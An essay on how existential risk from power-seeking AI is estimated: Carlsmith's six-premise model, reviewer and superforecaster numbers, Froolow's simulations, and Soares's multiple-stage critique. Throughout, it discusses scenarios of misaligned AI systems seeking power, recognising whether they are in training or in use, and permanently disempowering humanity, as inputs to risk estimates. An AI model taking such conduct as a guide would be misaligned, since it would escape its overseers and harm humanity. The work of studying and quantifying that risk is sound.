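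Daniel Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, but he gave a total of 65%. He and Soares were among the reviewers who suspected that multiplying many steps pushes the answer down. Soares used only three steps, whose product is 77%. AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*, a table of published estimates, lists Soares at 77% and describes him as using the same model as Carlsmith. But he offered the number as a minimum, and much of his review was about his refusal to use Carlsmith's steps.

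These estimates are not a survey of expert opinion. A funder chose the reviewers, some of them worked in the same small community as Carlsmith, and a different dozen reviewers could have produced a very different middle estimate.

### Where the 9.15% came from

The median of the twelve totals in the table is a little under 3%, but the Analytica version reports a median among the reviewers of 9.15%. A reader would naturally take that figure to be the median of the reviewers' totals.

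The difference comes from the order of the steps. When a user selects the median of all reviewers, the software takes the median answer to each premise and then multiplies the six medians. Doing the same with the table gives roughly 9 to 11%, depending on how one treats the incomplete answers. Without Levinstein, whose review Carlsmith added only in July 2023, the medians are 65, 80, 60, 64, 57 and 80%, and their product is 9.1%.

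This method produces a higher number because most reviewers with low totals strongly doubt one or two premises, and they doubt different ones. Wallace gives timelines 10%, the software engineer gives high-impact failures 10%, and Ben Garfinkel gives alignment difficulty 15%. Each low answer greatly lowers that reviewer's total but barely changes the median for that premise. So 9.15% is the total for an imaginary reviewer who gives the median answer on every premise. This is close to Neel Nanda's total, but most reviewers' totals were well below it.

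The software also shows blanks for a few reviewers, which its makers attribute to the reviewers' reluctance to accept the decomposition. That explanation fits Soares. Wallace and the computer scientist each left out a number for one premise, and the probabilities can't be multiplied if one is missing, whatever the reason.

### Twenty-one superforecasters

Open Philanthropy later paid the forecasting company Good Judgment to put nearly the same survey to 21 superforecasters. They first answered alone, then discussed the questions on a shared platform, and gave their final answers in May 2023. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, reported these medians:

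| | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith on each of the first three premises. Multiplying their medians through the premise on high-impact failures gives about a 10% chance that power-seeking AI does a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, not far below his 13.5%. They differ from him almost entirely over what happens next. He gave a 40% chance that such a disaster would lead to humans permanently losing power, and they gave 5%. The overall estimates, 5% for Carlsmith and 1% for the superforecasters, don't show that they roughly agree about the chance of the trillion-dollar disaster.

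Multiplying medians is no more reliable here than it was in the Analytica version. Multiplying the superforecasters' medians for all six premises gives 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% they gave as a total. The same method gave an answer about three times too high for the reviewers.

Carlsmith lowered his own estimate a little. He hadn't found the superforecasters' written arguments very persuasive, and he wasn't sure how far to trust their record on questions about the distant future. He had already assumed that many thoughtful people would give lower numbers than he did. He was especially unwilling to defer on the catastrophe premise, which he considered largely a question of ethics.

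### Premises that people found hard to answer

Some of the disagreement is about what the questions mean. The published table of reviews had headings of only one or two words. In the comments on Carlsmith's post, one reader who wasn't sure whether "timelines" referred to 2070 asked for the exact questions, and a second reader agreed. According to the spreadsheet behind the table, the computer scientist's answer on timelines could mean either more than 99% or more than 0.99%, and this reviewer may have misread the catastrophe premise.

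The trillion-dollar threshold caused more trouble. Carlsmith offered it as an illustration of "high-impact". For scale, he noted that Hurricane Katrina cost about $160 billion, the Chernobyl disaster about $770 billion and Covid-19 about $16 trillion in the United States alone. At the 2023 workshop on the Analytica model, participants pointed out that a takeover might not cause that much damage along the way. People might hand power to a system that seemed trustworthy, or a system might gain control quietly through manipulation and economic pressure. Someone who expects a quiet takeover could give high-impact failures a probability of 10%, which would lower her overall estimate even though she is no less worried. They also asked whether money spent on defence against AI systems should count towards the trillion.

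The alignment premise gave them a different problem. They read it as meaning that at least one APS system somewhere is misaligned, which leaves open whether well-behaved APS systems also exist. To answer the next premise, a reader has to consider worlds where good systems help defend against bad ones, where early accidents have led to strict controls, where a misaligned system appears too suddenly for anyone to react, and where every system is misaligned but progress is slow. She has to estimate the chance of a huge failure in each, then average those estimates, weighted by how likely each world is. Few people will do this in their heads, and the survey has no space for the working. *AI Probability Trees* identifies several more quantities implicit in the same premise, including how valuable the systems are and what political pressures their developers face.

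Reviewers also disagreed about how much strategic awareness a system needs. Eli Lifland and Thorstad both asked for a clearer definition, and one superforecaster gave two sets of forecasts for two readings of the term. Carlsmith averaged them into a usable number that corresponds to neither reading. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restated the argument with separate claims for some of these ideas, including that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use, and that some misaligned systems will seek power. Evidence is easier to match to narrow claims like these, but the review warns that they are not identical to Carlsmith's premises, so his probabilities can't simply be carried over.

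Most reviewers gave the last premise more than 70%, but even this premise depends on what the reader values. Two reviewers raised points about it that more research on AI wouldn't settle. Aschenbrenner gave it 50%, partly because he thought the AI systems' values might turn out better than human ones. Tarsney raised the possibility that humans ought to have given the systems power voluntarily.

### Finding a disagreement and settling it

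Wallace and the software engineer both put the total risk at 2%, but their answers to the individual premises imply different risks if somebody built an APS system tomorrow. Wallace's would rise to about 17%, because nearly all his optimism was about timelines, and the engineer's would rise to 2.5%.

The calculation can't show which inputs are right. Carlsmith gave alignment difficulty 40% and Thorstad gave it 0.1%, and the formula works with either. In his review, Thorstad asked for a more positive argument for instrumental convergence. He has since argued, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of the thesis and that none of its leading defences establishes one. The six-premise table helped show that this was where he and Carlsmith disagreed, but readers have to judge the paper on its arguments, which no slider in the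 model represents.

If Thorstad adopted Carlsmith's 40% for alignment difficulty, his total would rise from 0.00002% to about 0.009%, still far below Carlsmith's. Most of the remaining gap comes from the 0.5% Thorstad gave to disempowerment, because he also doubts that humanity's loss of power would be permanent.

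## Replacing single numbers with distributions

Carlsmith's reviewers gave one number per premise. A reviewer who is confident in 40% and one who finds anything from 5% to 90% plausible may both write 40%, and multiplying the numbers treats their answers alike. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (Froolow, 2022), written under a pseudonym by a modeller from health economics, argued that leaving out this uncertainty makes the risk look too high. It replaced each number with a distribution and concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI is below 3%. Froolow took the method and the word "dissolving" from a paper about whether alien civilisations exist.

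### A method from the search for aliens

The Fermi paradox is the puzzle that the galaxy has so many stars that intelligent life ought to be common, yet nobody has seen any sign of it. Estimates of the number of detectable civilisations usually rely on the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, such as the fraction of stars with planets and the fraction of habitable planets where life begins. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that the puzzle arises because people enter a single number for each factor.

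"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives a toy example in which the chance that intelligent life arises at a given star is the product of nine factors, each somewhere between 0 and 0.2. Setting every factor to its midpoint, 0.1, gives a product of one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should contain about 100 civilisations. The chance that it contains none is then e⁻¹⁰⁰, or 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if a computer draws each factor at random from its range, 21.45% of the simulated galaxies are empty, because a few low draws make the product tiny.

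"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gathered published estimates of each factor in the Drake equation, picked one per factor at random, multiplied them, and repeated this many times. One result might combine one scientist's figure for planets with another's for the origin of life. The resulting estimates of the number of civilisations in our galaxy had a mean of 53 million and a median of 100, yet 30% of them were below one.

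### Forty-two answers and 5,000 simulated worlds

Froolow applied the same method to AI for a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that had put the risk at 15% and invited arguments for changing its mind. The fund asked about the risk if somebody invents artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system with human-level ability across most tasks. Froolow therefore dropped Carlsmith's premise about timelines and added one to exclude cases where people deliberately give the AI a catastrophic task.

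Forty-two people answered a survey advertised to readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten and the forums LessWrong and Effective Altruism Forum. Fourteen of them considered themselves at least marginally expert. These were the average answers, in per cent:

| Premise, given that somebody invents AGI | All 42 | The 14 experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 97.2 | 95.1 |
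| Aligned systems are at first much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones | 72.8 | 75.6 |
| Nobody deliberately gives it a catastrophic task | 62.5 | 69.3 |
| It meets inputs that give it the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1 | 85.9 |
| It permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0 | 75.9 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2 | 91.1 |
| Product of the six averages | 18.7 | 29.6 |
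| Total risk, asked directly | 23.2 | 39.1 |

Each average is a geometric mean of odds. Calculating one means converting each probability *p* to odds, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), multiplying the odds of all *n* people, taking the *n*th root and converting the result back to a probability. An answer of 0% or 100% breaks this calculation, so Froolow changed those answers to 1% and 99%. As a result, someone who wrote 99.9% counted as more certain than someone who wrote 100%.

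In each of 5,000 runs, a spreadsheet picked one respondent's answer to each of six questions at random and multiplied the answers. Froolow called the results possible worlds, and their geometric mean of odds was 1.6%. According to a reader who quoted the essay's chart, the risk was below 1% in 33.2% of the worlds and above 35% in 7.6%. According to the essay's text, it was below 1% in about 38% of the worlds and below 3% in about half.

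The results bunch at the low end because a high draw can't make up for a low one. Raising a premise from 60% to 100% multiplies the product by less than two, while lowering it to 6% divides the product by ten. Froolow compared this to a knockout tournament, where one loss eliminates a team however well it played before.

A minority of answers therefore has a large effect. Ten of the 42 respondents gave at least one probability below 10%. When a commenter asked about outliers, Froolow removed the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, and the geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to about 7%. Froolow had described 1.6% as the community's best guess, but acknowledged in the comments that almost every respondent put the risk higher.

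### Which average to bet on

One commenter argued that the right probability to bet on is the arithmetic mean of the risk across the simulated worlds, 9.65%, rather than 1.6%. Another reader's figures put the risk above 35% in 7.6% of the worlds. If so, those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or about 2.7%, to the overall risk, which is more than 1.6% even if every other world is safe.

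The first commenter illustrated the point with two coin flips. The first coin is fair. If it lands heads, the second flip uses a coin that lands heads 99% of the time, and if it lands tails, the second flip uses a coin that lands heads 1% of the time. The chance that the second flip lands heads is 50%, the arithmetic mean of 99% and 1%. The geometric mean is about 10%. The geometric mean for tails is also about 10%, so the two probabilities add up to about 20% rather than 100%.

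Froolow replied that the essay had averaged odds, not probabilities. Averaging odds fixes the second fault. If the odds of heads are 99 to 1 in one case and 1 to 99 in the other, their geometric mean is 1 to 1, so heads and tails each get a probability of 50%.

But the example works only because it is symmetrical. In the commenter's second example, you flip a fair coin and a coin that lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, and you win if both land heads. If the two biases are equally likely, your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, which averages to 25%. Using the geometric mean of the odds instead gives about 9%. Suppose a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20. At 25%, the bet gains $5 on average and is worth taking, but someone who trusted the 9% would expect to lose $11 and refuse.

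The geometric mean of odds is easier to justify for combining forecasts from several people. One forecaster compared the methods on 847 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. With recent predictions weighted more heavily, the geometric mean of odds had a slightly lower average squared error (0.116) than the arithmetic mean (0.122). This may be because each forecaster knows something the others don't, so a confident forecast may contain information that an arithmetic mean would mostly lose.

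People disagree about how to combine experts' probabilities. The post *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of someone who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and doesn't know which to trust. Averaging the probabilities gives 5.5%, while averaging the log odds gives 3.2%. If exactly one expert is right and each is equally likely to be, 5.5% follows from the rules of probability. Those rules don't settle the answer so simply if both experts have useful but partial evidence.

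Froolow's 5,000 simulated results could represent either imaginary forecasters or possible worlds. The essay describes them as possible worlds, only one of which is ours. On that reading, the commenter is right that the betting probability is 9.65%.

Froolow only weakly preferred the geometric mean and thought the argument over averages missed the main point. Planning depends on the distribution, which any average only summarizes. The essay compares relying on the mean to ordering trousers with 1.97 legs because that is the average number of legs per person.

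### What uncertainty does to the mean and the median

Replacing single numbers with distributions can change an estimate a lot or hardly at all, depending partly on the type of average used. The essay gets 18.7% by multiplying the averages and 1.6% from the simulation, and attributes the difference to uncertainty. But in the comments, Froolow multiplied the arithmetic means of the answers to the six questions and got 9.74%, almost the same as the arithmetic mean of the simulated worlds, 9.65%.

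This follows from the definition of covariance, which measures whether two quantities tend to be high or low together. Write E for the mean:

cov(x, y) = E[(x − E[x])(y − E[y])] = E[xy] − E[x]E[y]

Rearranging gives

E[xy] = E[x]E[y] + cov(x, y).

If x and y are independent, their covariance is zero, so the mean of their product equals the product of their means, however wide the two distributions are. The same holds for six independent premises. The median of a product need not equal the product of the medians.

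The table shows the risk under two model structures, each with two independent premises. Each premise is equally likely to have a probability of 0.1 or 0.9. In the conjunctive model, the premises are steps, and catastrophe happens only if both occur. In the disjunctive model, each premise is that a safeguard works, and catastrophe happens if at least one safeguard fails.

| First probability | Second probability | Risk if catastrophe needs both steps | Risk if survival needs both safeguards |
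|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| **Mean** | | **0.25** | **0.75** |
| **Median** | | **0.09** | **0.91** |

Entering 0.5 for every input would have given 0.25 in the conjunctive model and 0.75 in the disjunctive one, the same as the means. Uncertainty lowers the conjunctive model's median to 0.09 and raises the disjunctive model's to 0.91. The geometric mean of odds moves in the same directions but less far, to about 0.125 and 0.875. Summarising a model by its median therefore makes uncertainty appear to lower the risk if the model lists steps to catastrophe, and to raise it if the model lists steps to survival. This doesn't settle the dispute over which structure suits AI.

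The 2023 Analytica model lets readers watch this happen with Carlsmith's six premises. It represents uncertainty about each probability (second-order uncertainty, which its makers call meta-uncertainty) as a bell curve on the logarithm of the odds, which keeps the probability between 0 and 1. A reader can start from Carlsmith's values and gradually widen all six curves. As they widen, the median risk falls from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean barely moves. The mean falls slightly because the program fixes each premise's median, so widening the curve shifts the premise's mean a little. If the program fixed the means instead, the mean risk would not change.

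The makers asked why being less certain of your own beliefs should make the world safer. If it did, research on AI risk would be alarming, because reducing the uncertainty would push the median back up. They answered that a lower median doesn't mean a lower chance of catastrophe, because that chance is the mean of the distribution.

### When the errors go together

The mean stays the same only if the draws are independent. Suppose the two premises in the example are always both 0.1 or both 0.9. The product is then 0.01 or 0.81, and the mean rises from 0.25 to 0.41. The increase of 0.16 is the covariance. If one premise is always high when the other is low, the product is always 0.09 and so is the mean. In the disjunctive model, safeguards that are always strong together or weak together lower the mean risk from 0.75 to 0.59.

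Carlsmith's probability for each premise is conditional on the earlier ones. This accounts for the earlier events having happened, but not for the possibility that the estimator makes the same mistake throughout. Someone who underestimates how capable AI systems will become may also underestimate both the probability of disempowerment and the incentives to build the systems.

One of Froolow's critics imagined two people who assign probabilities to the same six premises. One gives each premise 10% and the other gives each 99%, so multiplying them yields a risk of one in a million for the first person and 94% for the second. If each person is equally likely to be right, the risk is 47%. But a simulation that randomly picks one person's probability for each premise nearly always mixes the two, and its mean is only 2.6%.

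Froolow's survey showed a milder version of the same thing. Another commenter suggested multiplying each respondent's own six answers before averaging, to keep each optimist's or pessimist's answers together. This raised the arithmetic mean from about 9.6% to 17.3%, and the geometric mean of odds from 1.6% to 2.3%. Froolow didn't consider the change fatal, given that the uncertainty covers an order of magnitude. But 17.3% is above the Future Fund's 15%, so the arithmetic mean gives the fund no reason to lower its estimate.

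The new figures also cast doubt on the respondents' answers. Froolow took the closeness of the 18.7% product and the 23.2% direct estimate as a sign that respondents were consistent, but the 18.7% is the product of the group's averages. The average of the respondents' own products is 2.3%, a tenth of the direct estimate, when calculated as the geometric mean of odds, the method the survey table uses for the direct estimates. Some respondents evidently gave answers whose product was far below the risk they believed in. They may have forgotten to assume the earlier premises, or had in mind routes to catastrophe that the six steps leave out.

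The Analytica model also samples the probability of each premise independently. When its distributions are fitted to the reviewers' answers, a chart of the results shows about 10% of experts putting the risk above 17%, and about 5% putting it above 27%. Yet three of the twelve reviewers gave totals of 30% or more. Those three were pessimistic about nearly every premise, a pattern that independent sampling rarely produces.

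### Why the result holds for aliens

Both problems involve multiplying uncertain factors, so the mathematics is the same. But Sandberg and colleagues wanted the chance that the whole galaxy is empty, while a catastrophe model estimates the chance of one event on one planet.

In the toy example, setting each of the nine factors to its midpoint gives a one-in-a-billion chance of intelligent life at a single star. Replacing the midpoints with distributions leaves the mean chance unchanged, because the factors are independent. The single-star case is the one that resembles AI risk.

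The difference appears when the same unknown chance applies to 100 billion stars. If the expected number of civilisations is N, the chance of an empty galaxy is about e⁻ᴺ. This is practically zero at N = 100, and raising N to a million can't make it much lower, but at N = 0.01 the galaxy is almost certainly empty. Averaging e⁻ᴺ over the possible values of N therefore gives a very different answer from putting the average N into the formula. The averaged chance is roughly the share of the distribution that lies below about one civilisation, and widening the distribution increases that share.

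Froolow quoted an illustration by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which God flips a coin and creates ten billion alien civilisations on heads and none on tails. The average is five billion, but nobody should be surprised to find none. A commenter adapted the illustration to AI, with the coin deciding whether the risk of extinction is 3% or 33%. The overall chance of extinction is then the mean of the two, 18%, so the mean is the right number to use in this case.

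### When a decision should use the spread

For a single bet at fixed stakes, only the mean matters. The spread becomes useful if somebody can find out more before acting. Froolow gave the example of a house with a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then tells the owner that houses wired by an electrician called Smith have a 50% chance and all others have a 1% chance. The owner should now find out who did the wiring. If it was Smith, she should rewire the house or sell it. If it wasn't, she can stop paying for expensive insurance.

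Suppose a safeguard would halve the risk from AI, and is worth its cost only if it cuts that risk by at least three percentage points (the numbers are invented). If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, the average cut is five points, so the safeguard is worth buying. But someone who could first find out which figure is right would buy it only if the risk were 19%, and would avoid a wasted expense half the time. If the risk is equally likely to be 9.9% or 10.1%, the mean is the same, but finding out which is right has no value because the safeguard is worth buying either way.

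The spread of a distribution can also change how much an intervention achieves. Suppose a research programme would halve the odds of catastrophe. If the risk is 50%, the programme would lower it to 33%, a cut of 17 percentage points. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 99%, the mean is still 50%, but the average cut is only about 0.7 points. One of Froolow's commenters made this point about alignment, where further effort may make little difference if the problem is either very easy or nearly impossible.

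Given this spread, Froolow advised funders to prepare separate strategies for low-risk and high-risk worlds and to spend more on learning which one we live in. To find the most informative premise, Froolow compared the simulated worlds with risk below 3% to those with risk above 35%. The best candidate was whether a misaligned AI could go on to disempower humanity. Self-described experts also differed most from the whole group on this premise (75.9% against 57.0%).

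This advice works only if the spread reflects uncertainty about the world, but the survey measured disagreement between people. If every respondent gives a premise 50%, they might all think the premise depends on an event nobody can predict, or they might all think the problem is either easy or almost hopeless and research would soon show which. Research would be very valuable in the second case, but the survey would show no spread in either.

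Froolow could have separated these cases by asking each person for a distribution, but deliberately did not, because the simulation would generate the distributions. Some respondents said their views were too complicated for a single number, for instance because their distribution had two separate peaks.

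## Changing the structure instead of the inputs

A reader who moves a slider or widens a distribution keeps the author's list of quantities and rule for combining them. If the list leaves something out, no slider setting will show it. The two-premise model used earlier has a 0.5 chance that somebody builds a system capable of overpowering humanity and a 0.2 chance of catastrophe if they do. Setting the first premise to zero brings the output to zero. But if many weaker systems together had a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe in worlds where nobody builds the powerful one, the total would be 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.04, or 12%, and preventing the powerful system would lower it only to 4%. A reader could get 12% from the original model by raising the second premise to 0.24, but the model would still imply that preventing one kind of system removes all the danger.

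Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* puts the probability that all six of its premises are true at about 5%, and treats that as roughly the chance of catastrophe from misaligned, power-seeking AI. One comment on the report pointed out that the two are equal only if such a catastrophe can't happen when a premise is false. Carlsmith accepted that it could, but thought these cases made up much less than half of the total risk.

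Froolow, the health-economics modeller who replaced Carlsmith's single numbers with distributions, wrote a second essay, this one about model structure. A search of the main forums had found many methods for estimating inputs, including expert surveys, prediction markets and comparisons with biological brains, but only one fully specified structure, Carlsmith's. Froolow compared refining the inputs of a badly structured model to following a bad recipe more precisely.

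### A race instead of a chain

The second essay was an entry in an Open Philanthropy contest on the risk of losing control of AGI if somebody develops it by 2070. Carlsmith's structure covers whether events will lead to catastrophe. Froolow argued that it matters whether a catastrophe or a lasting solution to alignment comes first. If researchers find such a solution in 2050, it prevents a catastrophe that would have happened in 2055. The idea came from Apart Research, and Froolow built a model to see how much difference the order made.

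A simple version shows why timing matters. Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe and a 4% chance of a lasting solution, and that whichever comes first rules out the other. In each year that begins with neither, there is a 5% chance that the race ends, and one time in five it ends in catastrophe. With *c* for the yearly chance of catastrophe and *s* for that of a solution, the chance that catastrophe comes first is

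c + c(1 − c − s) + c(1 − c − s)² + … = c ÷ (c + s) = 0.01 ÷ 0.05 = 20%.

If no solution were possible, catastrophe would eventually be certain. Its probability over 45 years would be 36%, compared with 18% when a solution can come first. If the danger starts ten years later but researchers begin now, they have a 34% chance of finishing before it starts, and the overall risk falls from 20% to about 13%. An estimate that only multiplies premises together has no input for a solution or a delay, so its author has to work out the effect of a delay separately and then adjust a premise by hand.

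Froolow's model has three competitors:

- An out-of-control AI, which must pass through steps like Carlsmith's.
- A solution to alignment so complete that the risk from out-of-control AI drops to zero.
- Another catastrophe, such as a pandemic, an asteroid or a permanent totalitarian government. This group also includes people deliberately using AI to cause a catastrophe.

Each step has a probability and a duration. The spreadsheet simulates the steps thousands of times and counts how often each outcome comes first. Froolow fixed the probabilities at their averages and varied only the durations, so that nobody could attribute the result to the sampling method in the first essay.

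The times came from a survey that Froolow ran in 2022 among people who follow AI risk. Their median date for catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, depending on how the question was asked, and their median date for solving alignment was 2060. A model that used only the medians would always put the solution a few years after the catastrophe. But about 20% of the respondents put the solution before the catastrophe, so when the model drew dates from the whole range of answers, the solution sometimes came first.

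The risk from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%, or by about a third. (The essay once calls this a 30% increase, evidently a slip.) Part of that fall doesn't make anyone safer, because some of the lost probability went to the other catastrophes. For example, if a pandemic wipes out humanity in 2040, no AI can do so in 2055. Moving the date of invention from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk. Froolow calculated that each year of delay added about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a good outcome, but doubted that the model was good enough to support such a figure.

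Froolow listed several weaknesses in the model. It treats alignment as a single discovery, although progress may come in stages. It assumes that researchers are short of time, when they might instead be short of money or expertise. It also leaves out the possibility that governments will speed up or slow down the research. Carlsmith's model is less detailed and so avoids these mistakes. Froolow claimed only to have built a model better suited to a question with a deadline, not a better model overall. Textbooks advise against forcing time into a chain of probabilities, and Froolow agreed after trying it.

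Each run can combine one survey respondent's date for catastrophe with another's date for a solution, even if both dates depend on how fast AI develops. The race may also count the solution twice, because someone who expects researchers to solve alignment in time might already have given a low probability that AI disempowers humanity for that reason. Froolow admitted that some of the questions were ambiguous, so it is hard to know how much of the fall from 9.8% to 6.7% is double counting.

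One reply to the essay objected to Froolow's use of "s-risk" for a government that permanently limits human flourishing, because people who study s-risks usually mean suffering on a huge scale. People under such a government could be reasonably comfortable and still have no way to change or leave it. Froolow said the comment had cleared up a real confusion. A reader who takes the term in its usual sense may enter a much lower probability.

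### Whether many steps make the answer too low

Adding competitors lowered Froolow's estimate, but Nate Soares, the reviewer who put Carlsmith's risk above 77%, thought Carlsmith's structure already made the answer far too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Soares, 2021), he argued that people who want to seem reasonably uncertain give each step a probability near 50%, which pushes the overall probability towards 1 in 2ⁿ for *n* steps. Three steps lead to 12.5% and six to about 1.6%, whatever the subject, and Carlsmith's estimate of 5% lies between these figures.

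Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute that Soares runs, had named this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* (Yudkowsky, 2016) was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver about Donald Trump's campaign for the 2016 Republican nomination. Silver had listed six stages and given Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four, so Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two. Prediction markets put it at 74%. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had judged the later stages by what he believed at the start, when he should have asked what he would believe about Trump once Trump had passed the first four.

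A commenter on the forum LessWrong explained the mistake with a jar of jelly beans that are either all red, all green or all blue. The chance of drawing 100 blue beans in a row is one in three, because if the first bean is blue, the rest are too. Someone who treated the draws as independent would multiply one-third by itself 100 times and get about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸.

People can also go wrong when they remember to make each step's probability conditional on the earlier steps. A forecaster who is unwilling to go above 80% on any step will never get more than 11% from a ten-step argument, even if every step is nearly certain. Soares tested himself by putting his own numbers into both versions of Carlsmith's argument, and got 77% from the three-step version and 69% from the six-step version. He had predicted a difference in this direction, but he chose the numbers quickly and knew what he was looking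 for. Carlsmith's own shorter version came out no higher than his longer one, which is weak evidence that the number of steps hadn't determined his answer.

Multiplying probabilities is valid for any number of steps, as long as each probability assumes the earlier steps. The errors come from the numbers people enter and the routes they leave out. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, calls the fallacy "purported" and allows that Silver may have been right to give Trump a low chance at the start, since the nomination surprised many people. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016), a reply to Yudkowsky, describes the problem as "a way to screw up predictive modeling". Others complained that the name encourages people to dismiss any staged estimate without finding a mistake in it.

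Carlsmith replied to Soares that some claims do need many things to happen. To estimate the chance that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, you ought to multiply the probabilities of those events. When one underlying fact would make several steps likely together, he thought the modeller should make that fact a premise. In Silver's forecast, that premise might have been that Trump was an unusually effective campaigner. In AI risk, it might be that capabilities will jump suddenly or that governments are generally incompetent.

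Carlsmith and Soares found one such link between two of the premises. Soares thought that few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, so a trillion-dollar disaster would seldom come as a separate warning. Carlsmith was sympathetic and had been considering raising his probability of disempowerment as a result. Readers would not have found this link by moving the sliders one at a time, because it concerns how the two premises relate.

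### Listing what must go right

Soares also proposed reversing the argument by listing what humanity needs to survive. In his example, it needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a research culture that takes alignment seriously. A cautious reader might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. These illustrative numbers imply a 77.5% risk, although they reflect the same kind of caution that led Carlsmith to estimate 5%.

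Carlsmith had also tried a positive version, in which he asked for the probability that each of his premises was false. Soares pointed out that this doesn't change the structure. Humanity still survives if any one premise fails, so Carlsmith's 5% risk just becomes a 95% chance of survival.

In 2022 Soares published a longer list of requirements, which together explained why he put the chance of ruin above 90% within our lifetimes. They fall into three groups:

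- The state of the world: for example, a leading organisation needs enough time to build an aligned system, and governments must not get in its way.
- The technical work: researchers have to see every lethal problem early enough to solve it, partly without an advanced system to study.
- The organisation that builds the system: its managers have to tell real solutions from fake ones under pressure, and its staff must keep the technology from leaking.

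The list has about sixteen items. Even if each had a 90% chance of going right, given that the earlier ones did, the chance of all sixteen going right would be only about 18.5%. Soares didn't assign probabilities to the items. Froolow admired the argument but wished Soares had done so.

A list of successes can mislead in the same way as a list of failures. A reader who can't go above 80% on any item will conclude that humanity is almost certainly doomed, and each added item lowers the estimated chance of survival. Carlsmith's main objection to the three-item version was that humanity might survive even if some of the items were missing. For instance, an incompetent research community could still solve an easy problem. If humanity has a 30% chance of surviving when at least one item is missing, the total chance of survival is 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.3, or about 46%, and the risk falls from 77.5%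 to 54%.

Soares had anticipated much of this. He called his list a toy model, said that success on one item could make up for failure on another, and agreed that the items are correlated, since a world competent enough to solve one would probably solve others. He therefore accepted that humanity's chances are at least as good as the chance that he is wrong about its competence. But he thought that chance was small, and cited the US government's early handling of Covid-19, including its restrictions on private testing. He thought a single surprise about human competence could improve the outlook much more than adding items to the list could worsen it.

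Some readers looked for what the list left out. One noticed that it assumes an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. If a reader gives that only a 50% chance, Soares's 90% becomes 45%. A defender of the list replied that humans are poor at science compared with what is possible, and that in 2017 AlphaGo Zero surpassed some 2,500 years of human skill at the board game Go after about 72 hours of playing against itself. He acknowledged that this doesn't prove the same would happen in work that depends on physical experiments. Another reader said the list leaves out the possibility that early accidents will lead to a huge effort to prevent worse ones.

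The team behind the 2023 Analytica model didn't choose between the two structures. If many companies can build a dangerous system and a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, it makes sense to list the safeguards that all have to hold. If people can recover from mistakes in ways that nobody can describe in advance, such a list requires too much. The team noted that humanity got through earlier dangers without a complete plan. Participants in its workshop thought Carlsmith's structure was biased towards optimism, but they didn't want to replace it with one biased towards pessimism.

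Soares himself suggested filling in both a list of failures and a list of successes. Someone who gets a 5% risk from the first and a 77.5% risk from the second has contradicted herself, because her chances of catastrophe (5%) and survival (22.5%) don't add up to 100%. She can then look for the cause, such as an item that isn't necessary or a probability that she kept near the middle out of caution.

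### Adding up scenarios

Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, used a structure that avoids long chains. He described thirteen ways the century could turn out, gave each a probability and added up the ones in which AI causes an existential catastrophe. AI Impacts reproduces the list. These are the five scenarios that make up the total:

| Scenario by 2100 | Probability |
|---|---|
| A rogue AI takes permanent control of the world | 13% |
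| AI is broadly aligned with human values, but people cause an existential catastrophe by abusing animals or digital minds | 7% |
| A group of people uses AI to take over the world | 4% |
| A rogue AI causes human extinction | 1% |
| A group of people uses AI to take over and causes human extinction | 0.2% |
| **Total** | **25.2%** |

Wildeford later lowered his estimate to 22%. Of the original 25.2%, only 14 percentage points come from rogue AI, the part that resembles Carlsmith's question. More than a quarter of the original estimate comes from the mistreatment of animals or digital minds, which many other authors wouldn't count at all. A second comment on Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* warned that an author can lower an estimate of one kind of risk by defining it narrowly and moving the rest into another category. The commenter therefore wanted authors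 to publish their total for all AI risks too.

Adding probabilities works only if the scenarios don't overlap. Wildeford's thirteen scenarios add up to 100.5%, which is close enough to 100%. But readers may divide the scenarios differently than the author does. In another version of the list, Wildeford gave 9% to a rogue AI controlling the world and 1% to a rogue AI causing extinction. A commenter asked what was happening to people in the other 8%. The commenter had evidently read extinction as part of the 9%, in which case the two scenarios would total 9% instead of 10%.

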